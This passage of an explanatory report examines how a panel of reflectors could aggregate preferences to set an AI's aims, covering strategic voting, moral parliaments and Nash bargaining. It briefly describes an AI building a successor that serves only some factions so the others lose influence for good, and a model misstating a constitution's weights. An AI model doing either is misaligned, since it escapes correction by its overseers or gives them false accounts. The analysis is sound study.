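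No lottery that always elects a Condorcet winner can fully solve this. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (Brandt, Lederer and Suksompong, 2022) uses a weaker standard than Gibbard's, on which a lie succeeds only if it is more likely to give the liar a better outcome than a worse one. With four or more options, every rule that always elects a Condorcet winner fails even this standard. Maximal lotteries don't help camps B and C either, because P is a Condorcet winner and is therefore certain to win.

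### Would idealized reflectors vote honestly?

The theorems show that voters can benefit from lying, but not that reflectors would lie. Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed giving options more points the higher each voter ranks them, said his method was "intended for only honest men". If reflection made people more honest, a panel could use scoring and would probably choose M, but reflection might also make them better at voting strategically.

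Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, tested how hard it is to learn to vote strategically by training more than 100,000 neural networks of 26 sizes to gain by misreporting preferences in simulated committees of 5 to 21 voters. The networks received only limited information about the other voters, such as which option would win each head-to-head vote. With that information, large enough networks learned to gain under all eight voting rules for two of the three methods used to generate preferences.

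Borda's method was especially vulnerable to manipulation. The most resistant rules overall were Minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and Split Cycle, which ignores the narrowest majority in each cycle. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first-place votes, was hard for the networks to exploit but more vulnerable to an ideal manipulator who knew every ballot. Reflectors who have talked for years may be closer to that ideal manipulator, so a panel shouldn't rely on manipulation being difficult.

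The researchers trained these networks to gain by lying, so we can't learn from the experiment whether reflectors would want to. Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?*, designed a test that could provide some evidence. It consists of 600 small elections, and a language model could gain by lying in half of them. The test also varies whether the instructions encourage honesty or strategy. They have not published results for any model, and they found no peer-reviewed study that measured the same thing.

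A panel could make strategic voting harder by collecting sealed scores before members know one another's preferences. If a member of A thought every pair of options equally likely to tie for first, she would have reason to score M at 100, since it is worth more to her than the average option. This would still exaggerate M's value to her, but it would help the compromise. However, the members would have to score the options before finishing their discussions, when their judgements might still be wrong.

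### When the options fall on a line

The theorems do not apply to some patterns of preference. Suppose nine reflectors must decide how many years to wait before taking an irreversible step, and their ideal answers are 10, 10, 20, 30, 50, 60, 80, 100 and 200. Each member likes an answer less the further it is from her ideal in either direction. Such preferences are single-peaked, meaning that everyone's rankings fit the same left-to-right ordering of the options.

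With an odd number of members, the middle answer, 50, is then a Condorcet winner, so no cycle can stop the panel from choosing it. Choosing the middle answer is also strategyproof. The member who wants 200 years gains nothing by asking for 1,000, because her answer is already above the middle. If the panel used the average instead, the same lie would raise the result from about 62 years to 151.

Deliberation might bring preferences closer to this pattern by helping people agree on what their disagreement is about. List and colleagues give the example of energy policy. People may learn that coal is cheap but dirty, wind is clean but expensive, and natural gas is in between. They can then disagree about which to choose while agreeing on how the options line up from cheap and dirty to clean and expensive.

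List and colleagues tested this with data from nine Deliberative Polls, covering 13 issues with three to five options each. Before and after each event, they calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single ordering:

| Issues or participants | Average change in that share |
|---|---|
| All 13 issues | +10.1 percentage points |
| Ten issues that had received little or moderate public attention | +13.4 |
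| Three issues that had received a lot | −0.6 |
| Participants who knew more at the end | +14.7 |
| Participants who knew less at the end | +5.2 |

Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the 13 issues and fell slightly on average. The change was larger among better-informed participants, which suggests that learning played a part, although better-informed people may also differ from others in other ways.

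This is encouraging for panels, but the shares remained well short of 100%. On the seven issues with the least prior attention, the average rose from about 49% to 63%. The increase makes cycles less likely, but the guarantee against lying holds only if everyone's preferences fit. The shares did not improve on the most familiar issues, which suggests that discussion may have diminishing returns. Long reflection could even make preferences less orderly if members who at first considered only cost and pollution came to care about fairness and beauty too.

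The preferences on the panel of nine can't be single-peaked. Each camp ranks M second, so M would have to sit next to P, Q and R, but an option on a line has only two neighbours. If the member of C left and R were no longer an option, the remaining preferences would fit the order P, M, Q. Five of the eight members would still want P, so both median members would be in camp A and P would win again. B might do better if the panel had many questions to decide, because the camps could then trade votes on the ones they cared less about.

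## The moral parliament

The moral parliament is a decision procedure built around compromise and vote trading, in which one member gives up a vote on one question in return for another member's vote on a different question. Its inventors meant it for a single person who is unsure which moral theory is true, but it could also serve as an aggregation rule for a panel.

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, offered the idea as a metaphor that seemed to get things roughly right. It works as follows:

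1. Each moral theory sends delegates to an imaginary parliament, in proportion to how probable the person thinks the theory is.
2. The delegates negotiate. They can trade votes, suggest new options or agree to support a compromise.
3. Each delegate votes for one option.
4. Each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.

The last step is proportional chances voting. Newberry and Ord, who recommend it, stress that delegates negotiate before they vote, so the winning option may be a compromise rather than anyone's favourite.

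The lottery gives large factions a reason to negotiate. A faction with 51 of 100 delegates would need nothing from the other 49 under majority rule, but in the lottery each vote for another option lowers its chance of winning by one percentage point, so even a small minority has something to offer. Bostrom gives the example of someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to total utilitarianism, which aims to maximize total happiness. The utilitarian delegates could give up their influence on most issues in exchange for getting their way on the one they care about most. The person might then donate part of their income to preventing human extinction and otherwise live selfishly.

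A real lottery would sometimes pick an option that hardly anyone supports. Bostrom therefore added a trick, which Newberry and Ord also adopt. The delegates negotiate and vote believing that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes always wins. Their belief in the lottery gives them a reason to compromise, while the actual rule prevents an option with little support from winning by chance.

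### Kira's dinner

Newberry and Ord illustrate the procedure with Kira, who is choosing between three dishes. Pork pie would be best for her own welfare, followed by linguine with clams and then lentil curry. She divides her confidence among four moral views, which gives her a parliament of 100 delegates:

| Dish | Human Welfare (40) | Vertebrate Welfare (30) | Animal Welfare (10) | No Pork (20) |
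|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Linguine with clams | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed |
| Lentil curry | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |

The first three views are forms of utilitarianism, which allow only the best available option. Human Welfare forbids the curry merely because Kira would enjoy it less.

If Kira followed her most probable theory, she would order the pork pie. If she chose the dish most likely to be permissible, she would order the linguine, which has a 50% chance of being permissible. Newberry and Ord think her parliament would probably choose the curry. Sixty delegates strongly oppose the pork pie and ten strongly oppose the linguine, so they have good reason to bargain against those dishes. Nobody strongly objects to the curry, though few delegates rank it first.

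This is a judgement about how the negotiation would go, and it depends on what the delegates can offer one another. The curry is the worst dish for Human Welfare, whose 40 delegates therefore have no reason to support it if dinner is the only thing on the agenda. They would want something in return, such as a more enjoyable holiday for Kira.

Without such a deal, the trick can backfire. Suppose the No Pork delegates, who don't mind which of the other two dishes wins, vote for the linguine. The linguine then beats the pork pie by 50 votes to 40. The Animal Welfare delegates ask them to support the curry instead, and they agree, since they believe this leaves the pork pie's chance at 40%. The linguine and the curry then have 30 votes each, so the pork pie wins with 40. The delegates had no reason to avoid splitting their votes, because splitting does no harm in the lottery they believe in.

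In a 2014 forum discussion, *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, one participant suggested eliminating the least popular option in each round, while the delegates believe every time that they are casting the only vote. This might fix the problem because the opponents of pork could then unite behind whichever dish remained, but it would require a more elaborate deception.

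### Why promises must be binding

The compromise M suits the panel of nine much better than the curry suits Kira's parliament, because all three camps prefer M to the lottery over their favourites. They should therefore all agree to vote for it. But each camp would then do better by breaking the agreement:

| What happens | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every camp votes for its favourite | 55.6 | 33.3 | 11.1 |
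| Every camp votes for M | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| This camp votes for its favourite, the others for M | 86.7 | 80 | 64.4 |

If only camp A defects, for example, P wins with probability 5/9 and M with probability 4/9, which is worth 5/9 × 100 + 4/9 × 70 = 86.7 to A. A member who moves her vote from M to her favourite shifts a ninth of the probability to it, whatever the others do, so a mere promise to support M is worthless. If everyone reasons this way, the result is the first row of the table.

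The promises must therefore be binding, which is hard to achieve with secret ballots. Members could sign agreements in advance and let the panel's software cast the promised votes. A participant in the 2014 discussion suggested letting delegates sell their votes, so that the seller has no vote left to switch. Both methods also make corrupt deals enforceable, so the panel would need rules about what members may offer.

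The terms of the agreement also matter. If A and B commit to M without waiting for C, the member of C can vote for R and get 64.4, while A and B get 62.2 each. A and B still do better than with no deal, so she can expect them to go ahead without her. A and B can prevent this by signing an agreement that takes effect only if all nine members join. She then gets 60 by signing and 11.1 by refusing.

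### Keeping the real rule secret

All of this assumes that camp A believes the lottery will decide the outcome. If its five members learn that the option with the most votes wins, they can vote for P and take everything.

A may refuse M even if it only suspects that the lottery is fake. If negotiations fail and every camp votes for its favourite, A gets 55.6 under a lottery and 100 under the real rule, so refusing M is the better gamble for A once it thinks the chance of a fake lottery is above about 32%.

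Newberry and Ord acknowledge that members of a real parliament would see through the deception, at least over time. They reply that Kira's delegates are imaginary, so we can stipulate that they don't know about it. This works for a thought experiment, but reflectors can think for themselves. Some may have read Bostrom's proposal before the designers recorded their starting state. Others could infer the deception from the results. If the leading option had 60% of the votes on each of ten occasions, there would be only a 0.6% chance of a real lottery picking it every time. A panel that voted once would have no such record, but its members could still ask why the designers would risk an unlucky draw.

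If designers deleted the relevant memories or blocked that line of thought, they would be doing the kind of tampering that protected reflection should exclude. They would also interfere with the members' reasoning about how institutions work, which the members may need to answer the question itself.

A further, moral objection is that the designers would be manipulating the panel, on the account of manipulation as hidden influence. Camp A would give up 30 points to avoid a risk that never existed. If no compromise were available, B and C would have the complaint instead, because they would negotiate and vote believing they had a combined 4 in 9 chance, when they had none. People could consent beforehand to being misled about the rules, but that would make them suspicious from the start.

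It seems better to run the lottery openly. If all nine members bind themselves to M, it is certain to win because it is the only option in the draw, so running the lottery openly does no harm when negotiations succeed. When they fail, the panel has a 1 in 9 chance of getting R, which eight members value at zero. The risk is more serious if someone wants an outcome that is terrible for everybody else. Excluding options with only one vote would remove that danger, but it would leave the member of C with nothing to bargain with.

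### One large vote or many small ones

In a moral parliament, a theory's influence depends on its number of delegates, regardless of how high the stakes are under that theory. Newberry and Ord count this as an advantage over maximizing expected value across theories, because a very improbable theory can dominate that calculation. For example, if someone maximizing expected value gave a tiny probability to a theory on which killing any insect, even by accident, is as bad as killing a person, they might still have to organize their whole life around not killing insects.

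The parliament has a different weakness, which is that it can make inconsistent decisions. Suppose three equally large factions have the cyclical preferences described earlier, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X. If the delegates vote on one pair at a time, they have nothing to trade. An AI following their decisions might pay a small fee to switch from Z to Y, another to switch to X, and a third to return to Z.

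If the delegates voted once on the whole plan, they would notice that it leads back to where it started and reject it. They could also trade across all the issues. But a person would have to work out every choice they will ever face to hold such a vote. Newberry and Ord therefore recommend convening the parliament for decisions with significant moral stakes and fairly clear options, even though some inconsistency will remain. They consider this inconsistency nearly unavoidable when limiting the influence of extreme theories, citing Nick Beckstead's proof that every approach to uncertainty is either reckless, timid or inconsistent in this way.

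A single large vote seems more feasible for a panel of reflectors, who have plenty of time and need to settle the AI's general aims rather than each of its actions. It also avoids a danger of repeated voting that participants in the 2014 discussion had worked on at two workshops. If the AI can build a successor that serves only some of the theories in the parliament, the delegates for those theories will all vote for it, and the others will permanently lose their influence. The participants found no voting system that reliably prevented this. A ban would need a definition of "successor" without loopholes. Delegates who believe in the lottery might agree to a ban in advance, since any of them could be excluded, but some might prefer to exclude their opponents first.

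### Small preferences against large ones

The parliament takes account of strong preferences only when delegates have something to trade. The 2014 discussion opened with a case in which they don't. On one theory, option X is vastly worse than Y, and on a slightly more probable theory, X is a tiny bit better. If this is the only decision and there is no third option, X wins the vote. Such a case could really occur, since someone on their deathbed might face exactly one such decision.

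Participants suggested several fixes, one of which is for the delegates to negotiate before they know which decisions will come up. Suppose two equally large factions know that they will face one of two questions, each with a 50% chance. The first faction cares twice as much about question 1 as about question 2, and the second faction has the opposite priorities. If they rely on the lottery, each has a 50% chance of winning whichever question comes up. If they agree that each will win the question it cares about more, both increase their expected gain by a third. Once they know the question, the faction that has to concede will want to back out, so this agreement must be binding as well. Negotiating early also doesn't help a faction that cares intensely about every question.

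Another suggestion was to add dummy bills, which the delegates believe are real but will never take effect. The minority could offer its votes on these in exchange for the vote that matters. The majority would then make a real concession and get nothing in return, so this has the same moral problem as the fake lottery.

The most direct fix is to count how strongly the delegates feel, but this has the same problems as scoring options from 0 to 100. One participant argued that rational delegates would always claim extreme preferences, because they could then demand more in return for changing their votes. Another replied that we could stipulate that everyone's true preferences are visible. Newberry and Ord similarly suggest that we could stipulate that delegates don't misrepresent their preferences. As with the secret rule, we can do this only with imaginary delegates.

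### Delegates who can't change their minds

The delegates' fixed aims do little harm in Kira's parliament because Kira herself can still learn. If she hears a good argument against Human Welfare, she can lower her confidence in it, and it will lose seats. But a panel has nobody above it to reassign the seats. If it replaced its members with delegates too early, camp A's delegates would keep bargaining for P even after an argument that would have persuaded every real member of A to abandon P.

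A participant in the 2014 discussion proposed delegates whose aims can change. Suppose one delegate cares a lot about issue 1 and a little about issue 2, and another has the opposite priorities. Instead of exchanging votes, each would change its own aims to slightly prefer the other's side on the issue it cares less about. The changes would last until the vote, and the participant thought they could work as a kind of persuasion.

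This isn't persuasion in this report's sense, though, because the delegates change their aims in return for a concession, not because they have heard a reason. Another participant objected to making delegates more like people because it would allow flattery, loyalty tests, misleading framing and lies, whereas simple delegates keep the hard moral reasoning inside each theory. That is a good argument for keeping aims fixed during the bargaining, but only if there has already been a chance for arguments to change minds.

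A panel could combine the two by giving each reflector 100 delegates to divide among moral views according to how convincing she finds them. A member of A who became 40% convinced of B's view would move 40 of the panel's 900 delegates to B. The delegates would bargain with fixed aims, and the reflectors could revise the allocation after further discussion. But a reflector could give her preferred view more delegates by reporting complete certainty, so this method would discourage reflectors from admitting doubt.

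### Attempts to build one

Rethink Priorities' *Moral Parliament Tool* lets users fill a parliament with different worldviews and see how it would divide money among charitable projects. The research organization used it to model the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Drawing on a 2019 survey, it gave two thirds of the seats to various kinds of utilitarians. The same parliament then considered nine projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of global catastrophes, under several decision methods:

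| Method | Where the money went |
|---|---|
| Follow the worldview with the most seats | Preventing global catastrophes |
| Maximize expected value across worldviews | Shrimp welfare and AI risk |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare only |
| Approval voting | A mixture, with little for standard global health projects |
| Each worldview spends its own share, with or without bargaining | The widest mixture |

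Changing the method therefore made a large difference even when the seats stayed the same. Some of that difference comes from the tool's design, because its ranked-choice voting always gives everything to one project. The comparison also left out proportional chances voting, and none of its results depend on delegates inventing a compromise.

Work on AI has used the idea in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) proposed that when theories can't be compared on one scale, each theory's influence should be proportional only to its probability, and therefore used voting systems. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) suggested that a powerful AI could decide how to act by simulating a moral parliament instead of committing to a single value system.

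Ouwerx, Forster and Ragoler (2023), in *Automated Parliaments*, designed a version that uses language models. Each delegation has one model that writes an answer, another that revises the other delegations' answers, and a third that scores how well every answer fits the delegation's theory. To discourage delegates from merely pleasing the others, a revision earns a bonus for winning only if it also scores well by the delegate's own theory. The delegates believe that proportional chances voting will decide, but the answer with the highest weighted score wins. This keeps the deception but replaces the most-votes rule with scoring. The researchers tested only the scoring, which had 57.3% less error than a simple prompt, so they did not show that the delegates would find good compromises.

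In *Simulating Ethics*, Zohny (2025) let language-model personas debate which patients should get scarce ventilators. Two panels of six gave opening statements, replied to one another and voted by secret ballot. Four personas sat on both panels, joined by a Catholic bioethicist and a care ethicist on the first and by a Kantian and a legal adviser on the second. Both panels voted 4–2 for the same policy, which ranked patients by prognosis and used a weighted lottery to break ties. But three of the four shared personas changed their votes, according to the vote tallies in the Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Press Replay on Ethics*.

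The consequentialist switched after considering lawsuits, lost public trust and the distress of staff who would have to withdraw ventilators. A delegate with fixed aims could do the same, because these are facts about how to achieve its aims. The virtue ethicist's move to the Kantian's side looks more like a change in moral judgement. However, Zohny ran only one debate with each panel, so some of the changes may be due to chance, and the personas sometimes cited studies that don't exist. The personas also couldn't trade votes or propose new policies, and Zohny suggests allowing both.

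A 2026 project, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, used six delegates to write a constitution for a superintelligent AI. Five represented ethical traditions such as Kantianism and virtue ethics. The sixth represented the "cosmic host", Bostrom's term for advanced civilizations that might set norms for the universe. As *ECL pilled models write constitutions for ASI* explains, each delegate proposed amendments to 37 clauses, and a further step merged the amendments into one document, with the cosmic host weighted at either 10% or 90%.

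The project then tested models with these documents in 30 fictional scenarios, mostly with three runs each. Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the cosmic host first in 18% of its choices without a constitution and in 35% with the 90% version. The share for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 changed by only three percentage points. In a later discussion, Gemini's replies repeatedly stated that the 10% document gave the cosmic host a weight of about 90%, although two other models quoted the correct text. The delegates in this project never bargained or voted, so the weights affected the result only through the model that merged the amendments and the models that read the finished document.

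## Bargaining from a disagreement point

In a moral parliament, the delegates negotiate freely, and it is hard to predict what deal they will strike. Bargaining theory, a branch of economics, replaces the negotiation with a formula, which a panel could use as its aggregation rule. Each camp would report how much it values the options, and software would calculate the compromise.

A bargaining problem has four parts:

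- The feasible outcomes are everything the parties could agree on, including lotteries between options.
- Each party has a utility for every outcome.
- Each party has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. On the panel of nine, camps A, B and C could have weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9.
- The disagreement point is what the parties will get if they fail to agree.

In 1950, the mathematician John Nash proposed choosing the outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point. With weights, the formula is the product, over all parties i, of (uᵢ − dᵢ)^(wᵢ). Here uᵢ is party i's utility from the proposed outcome, dᵢ is its utility from disagreement, and wᵢ is its weight. For the panel, the software would maximize

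(u_A − d_A)^(5/9) × (u_B − d_B)^(3/9) × (u_C − d_C)^(1/9)

and would consider only outcomes that leave every camp at least as well off as disagreement.

Maximizing the product of the parties' gains favours options that spread gains evenly. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give the example of two equally weighted parties choosing between an option that gains them 4 points each and one that gains them 2 and 6. The total is 8 either way, but the products are 16 and 12, so the first option wins. A small change counts as an improvement if the weighted percentage increases in some parties' gains add up to more than the weighted percentage decreases in the others'.

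### Why a product?

Nash derived the formula from four axioms, which Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out in a survey of the field:

- Pareto optimality: no other feasible outcome is better for one party and at least as good for the rest.
- Symmetry: if the parties' situations are interchangeable, they get equal utilities.
- Scale invariance: changing the units or the zero point of a party's utilities doesn't change the outcome.
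- Contraction independence: if the parties would choose an outcome from a long list, they also choose it from any shorter list that still contains it.

Only the equally weighted Nash solution satisfies all four. To prove this for two parties, we use scale invariance to rescale their utilities so that disagreement is worth 0 to both and the outcome with the highest product is worth 1 to both. No feasible outcome can then have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between that outcome, with a small probability, and the outcome worth 1 to each would have a higher product. We then add imaginary outcomes until the feasible set is symmetric, keeping every total at 2 or below. By symmetry and Pareto optimality, the parties must choose the outcome worth 1 to each. By contraction independence, removing the imaginary outcomes doesn't change this choice.

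If we drop symmetry, the remaining axioms allow unequal weights. Scale invariance is especially useful for a panel, because the camps' scores have no common scale. Doubling all of A's scores multiplies every product by the same factor, so the same outcome wins.

The formula also has some support as a prediction. In a standard model of haggling, two parties take turns making offers until one accepts. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky showed in 1986 that the more patient the parties are, the closer their deal comes to the Nash solution.

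### Two starting points for the panel of nine

Suppose first that every camp values the disagreement outcome at zero. The Nash solution is then the compromise M, whose weighted product is 68.8, compared with 39.2 for drawing a ballot at random. P scores zero because it gives B and C no gain.

Giving P a small probability doesn't help either. Moving one percentage point of probability from M to P would raise A's gain by 0.43% and lower the gains of B and C by 1% each. After weighting, the increase is 0.24% and the decreases total 0.44%. Camp A would need more than 70% of the total weight for the formula to assign P any probability.

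Now suppose the panel would draw a ballot at random if the camps failed to agree. Disagreement is then worth 55.6 to A, 33.3 to B and 11.1 to C. With this disagreement point, called the random-dictator point, the solution is roughly 90% M and 10% P, worth 73.1 to A, 62.8 to B and 53.8 to C.

A does better because its size now counts twice. Its five members give it a weight of 5/9, as before, but they also give it a 5/9 chance of getting P if talks fail. M therefore gives A only 14.4 points more than disagreement would, so each further point increases A's gain by a large percentage. Designers who want group size to count only once should not combine these weights with this disagreement point. The choice of disagreement point also affects whether threats are advantageous.

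### Equal concessions and weighted sums

Critics of Nash's axioms have mostly attacked contraction independence. Suppose two equally weighted parties can choose between outcomes worth (100, 0), (0, 100) and (75, 75), and that disagreement is worth zero to both. The Nash solution is (75, 75). If they discover an option worth (100, 70), the solution moves there, because 100 × 70 is more than 75 × 75. The second party loses 5 points even though the parties have more to choose from and neither's best possible result has changed.

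In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed a solution that prevents this. It finds the most that each party could get from any agreement the others would accept over disagreement. It then gives every party the same fraction of its maximum gain over disagreement, and makes that fraction as large as possible. In the example, adding the new option would raise both parties from 75 to 76.9, through a lottery with a 77% chance of the new option and a 23% chance of (0, 100).

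If disagreement is worth zero, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for the panel is about 91% M and 9% R, which is worth 63.6 to every camp. The lone member of C therefore gets as much as the five members of A, which may protect a minority too much.

Treutlein (2023) objects to this feature in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*. Treutlein asks what compromise distant agents who can't communicate might settle on. In one example, three players divide a surplus, and two of them have identical aims, so each benefits from whatever the other receives. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution devotes half the surplus to the pair's aims, as if they were one player, while the Nash solution devotes two thirds. Treutlein prefers Nash for this reason and because it has more support from models of haggling.

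A simpler method is to multiply each party's utility by its weight and choose the option with the highest total. On the panel, this amounts to scoring the options from 0 to 100, so it selects M if everyone is honest but again treats the camps' scales as comparable. Treutlein points out that any compromise that cannot be improved for everyone maximizes some weighted sum, so the difficulty is in choosing the weights.

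Rescaling everyone's utilities to have the same variance and then maximizing their sum can leave a party worse off than if it had refused to take part. In Treutlein's example, two players get 0 each if they pursue their own aims, while another combination of actions gives them −1 and 3. Their utilities already have equal variance, so the rule picks the second outcome because its total is higher, and the first player would do better to refuse. The Nash solution never leaves a party below the disagreement point.

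### Claiming that a compromise is worthless

Both bargaining solutions depend on the numbers the parties report. Suppose disagreement is worth zero and the member of C claims that M is worth only 5 to her instead of 60. The software then calculates that she gains very little from M, so it gives her a small chance of R. The table shows this and two other lies under the Nash solution, using the camps' true values.

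| What the camps report | Result | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | M | 70 | 70 | 60 |
| C claims M is worth 5 | 94% M, 6% R | 65.5 | 65.5 | 62.6 |
| A claims M is worth 20 | 56% M, 44% P | 83.3 | 38.9 | 33.3 |
| Every camp claims M is worth nothing | 56% P, 33% Q, 11% R | 55.6 | 33.3 | 11.1 |

To change the result, C has to greatly understate M's value, since any claim above 11.1 would leave the result at M. The last row is the same lottery as drawing a ballot at random, which gives camps no reason to lie but is wasteful. Once every camp has claimed that M is worthless, no camp can improve its result by being the only one to tell the truth.

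The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is even more vulnerable to C's lie. If she claims that M is worth 5, the result becomes about 61% M and 39% R. Her true value rises from 63.6 to 75.8, while the values for A and B fall to 42.4. She gains more because this solution doesn't adjust for how few members she represents.

By claiming that M is worth 5, C claims that she would give it up for a 6% chance of R, which makes her seem much keener on gambling than she is. *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining* (Crawford and Varian, 1979) studied lies of this kind. According to *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* (Kıbrıs, 2002), it found that under the Nash solution, each party does best to claim as little risk aversion as it can, whatever the other party does.

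Kıbrıs's 2008 survey gives an example in which the European Union and a country that wants to join bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the EU a low one. If both are indifferent to risk, the Nash solution is 1/2. If the country is instead averse to risk, with a payoff equal to the square root of the tariff, the solution falls to 1/3. The country can get back to 1/2 by pretending to be indifferent to risk.

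When two parties divide a single good, such lies lead to an equal split, which is tolerable. But these models don't let either party claim to like risk, so neither can claim that half the good is worth less than half as much as all of it. The panel has no such restriction, so a camp can claim that M is worth nothing.

Another fairly reassuring result on dividing goods comes from the economist Joel Sobel. In *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem* (1981), he let two parties lie about which goods they prefer as well as about their attitude to risk. Some of the resulting equilibria match what a competitive market would produce if both parties started with equal shares. A panel might therefore suffer less from lying when dividing resources than when choosing a single goal for everyone.

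Designers could compare a camp's claims with what its members wrote during the discussion. This would catch crude lies, but a mismatch could also mean that a reflector has honestly changed her mind about a compromise since then.

### Bargaining between moral theories

In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019), Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the weighted Nash solution to a person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory is a party to the bargaining, weighted by the probability that the person assigns to it.

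One advantage is that splitting a party into several identical parties doesn't change the result. If x is A's gain, a single party with weight 5/9 contributes x^(5/9) to the product. Five identical parties with weight 1/9 each contribute x^(1/9), which also multiplies to x^(5/9). Following the most probable theory lacks this property, because a theory can lose its lead if someone divides it into two versions.

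The Nash solution also strongly favours compromise. Suppose two theories each assign 1 to their own favourite option, 0 to the other's favourite and 0.7 to a third option. If disagreement is worth 0 to both, the solution is the third option whenever the first theory's probability is between 30% and 70%. Without the third option, the solution is a lottery in which each theory's favourite has a chance equal to that theory's probability.

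The result can therefore depend on how many decisions the parties settle at once. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's example is Jenny, who must either kill one person or let two die, and must also give $1 million either to reduce the risk of human extinction or to help homeless people. She is equally unsure between total utilitarianism and a common-sense view:

| Plan | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense view |
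|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, help homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, help homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each question separately, they can't compromise on either one, so Jenny should toss a fair coin for each. All four plans are then equally likely, which is worth 0 to each theory. If they bargain over the whole plan, each gives way on the question it cares less about, and Jenny lets two die and reduces extinction risk. This plan is worth 9 to each.

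Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem, because any bundle small enough to be practical seems arbitrary. On a panel, whoever groups the questions would also gain power. For instance, a chair who favours total utilitarianism and expects to win the coin toss on killing could keep that question separate from the one about the money.

They compare bargaining with maximizing expected choiceworthiness, or choosing the option with the highest average value across theories, weighted by the theories' probabilities. The version they take most seriously first puts the theories on a common scale by equalizing how widely their values are spread. This method gives the same results whether Jenny considers her two decisions together or separately, as long as the theories treat the decisions as separate issues and the theories' scales stay the same.

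Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main objection concerns risk. Suppose James wants to divide a donation between a charity for the poor and one for animals because he is unsure how much animals matter. If each theory's value rises in proportion to the money its charity gets, bargaining can recommend splitting the donation. But under bargaining, it is equally good to give everything to one charity, chosen by a suitably weighted coin toss. People drawn to splitting a donation usually don't feel that the coin toss would be just as good.

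This objection seems weaker for the panel of nine. The panel's utilities come from the camps' own preferences between lotteries, so the formula treats a gamble as equal to a certain outcome only when the camps do. But the objection is still a good reason to check that the reported utilities reflect how the reflectors feel about a single, irreversible gamble with the future.

In the 2019 version of their paper, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of maximizing expected choiceworthiness. They thought the best argument for bargaining was that it is less prone to fanaticism, where very improbable theories dominate decisions. The moral parliament also limits this problem. In the published version (2024), they left open which approach is better.

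### Giving each party its own budget

Kaczmarek and colleagues defend bargaining with a different disagreement point. They start with the example of Jane, who can't decide whether morality requires her to give her fortune to deworming programmes abroad or to local soup kitchens. They think she should divide the money in proportion to how probable she finds each view.

Maximizing expected choiceworthiness rarely recommends splitting resources between causes. Suppose Jane gives 60% probability to a view on which a dollar for deworming does five times as much good as one for soup kitchens, and 40% to a view on which the reverse is true. If the two views share a common scale and she gives d% of her money to deworming, the expected value is 260 + 0.8d. This increases with d, so she should give all her money to deworming.

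In Kaczmarek and colleagues' "moral marketplace" model, each theory owns a share of the person's resources equal to its probability. The theories can spend their shares as they like or trade with one another. If they don't make a deal, each spends its own share, so proportional division is the disagreement point. Jane's two theories have nothing to offer each other, so she splits the money.

Trade matters when acting on the theories separately would cancel out their effects. Suppose one theory recommends that Jane fund fertility treatment and the other recommends that she fund contraception. Each theory assigns 10 points to spending all the money on its own cause, −10 to spending it all on the other's cause and 3 to spending it all on malaria nets. If each theory's half of the money goes to its own cause, the effects cancel out and both theories get 0. The bargain is therefore to spend everything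 on malaria nets, which is worth 3 to both.

The size of the shares still matters. With 90% of the money, the first theory would get 8 points without a deal, so spending everything on nets would leave it worse off. But both theories would gain if some of the money for the causes that cancel out went to nets instead.

Some decisions can't be divided like a budget. Suppose a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. Jane can save all the animals in one shaft, or do nothing and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries. She is equally unsure whether a canary's life matters as much as a giraffe's or only a quarter as much:

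| Action | Canaries count equally | Canaries count a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Protect the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 18 | 9 |
| Toss a coin between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

For such cases, Kaczmarek and colleagues give each theory a lottery ticket instead of a budget. The disagreement point is then a coin toss, and both theories agree to do nothing because each ranks that above the toss.

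If bargaining fails, the lottery may have unpleasant results. Someone with 10% confidence that they should push a man in front of a trolley to save two others would have a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the three philosophers finds this plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive. They therefore offer a second version in which the lottery is fake, as in Bostrom's parliament, and the most likely action is always chosen. Reflectors would be just as likely to realize that this lottery is fake.

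Their reply to the problem about Jenny is that she should consider whatever plans she can decide on now. She can easily decide both questions together, so she should choose the compromise. A panel has time to settle very large bundles, but it would still face questions nobody had foreseen, and its members might disagree about which ones it was ready to decide.

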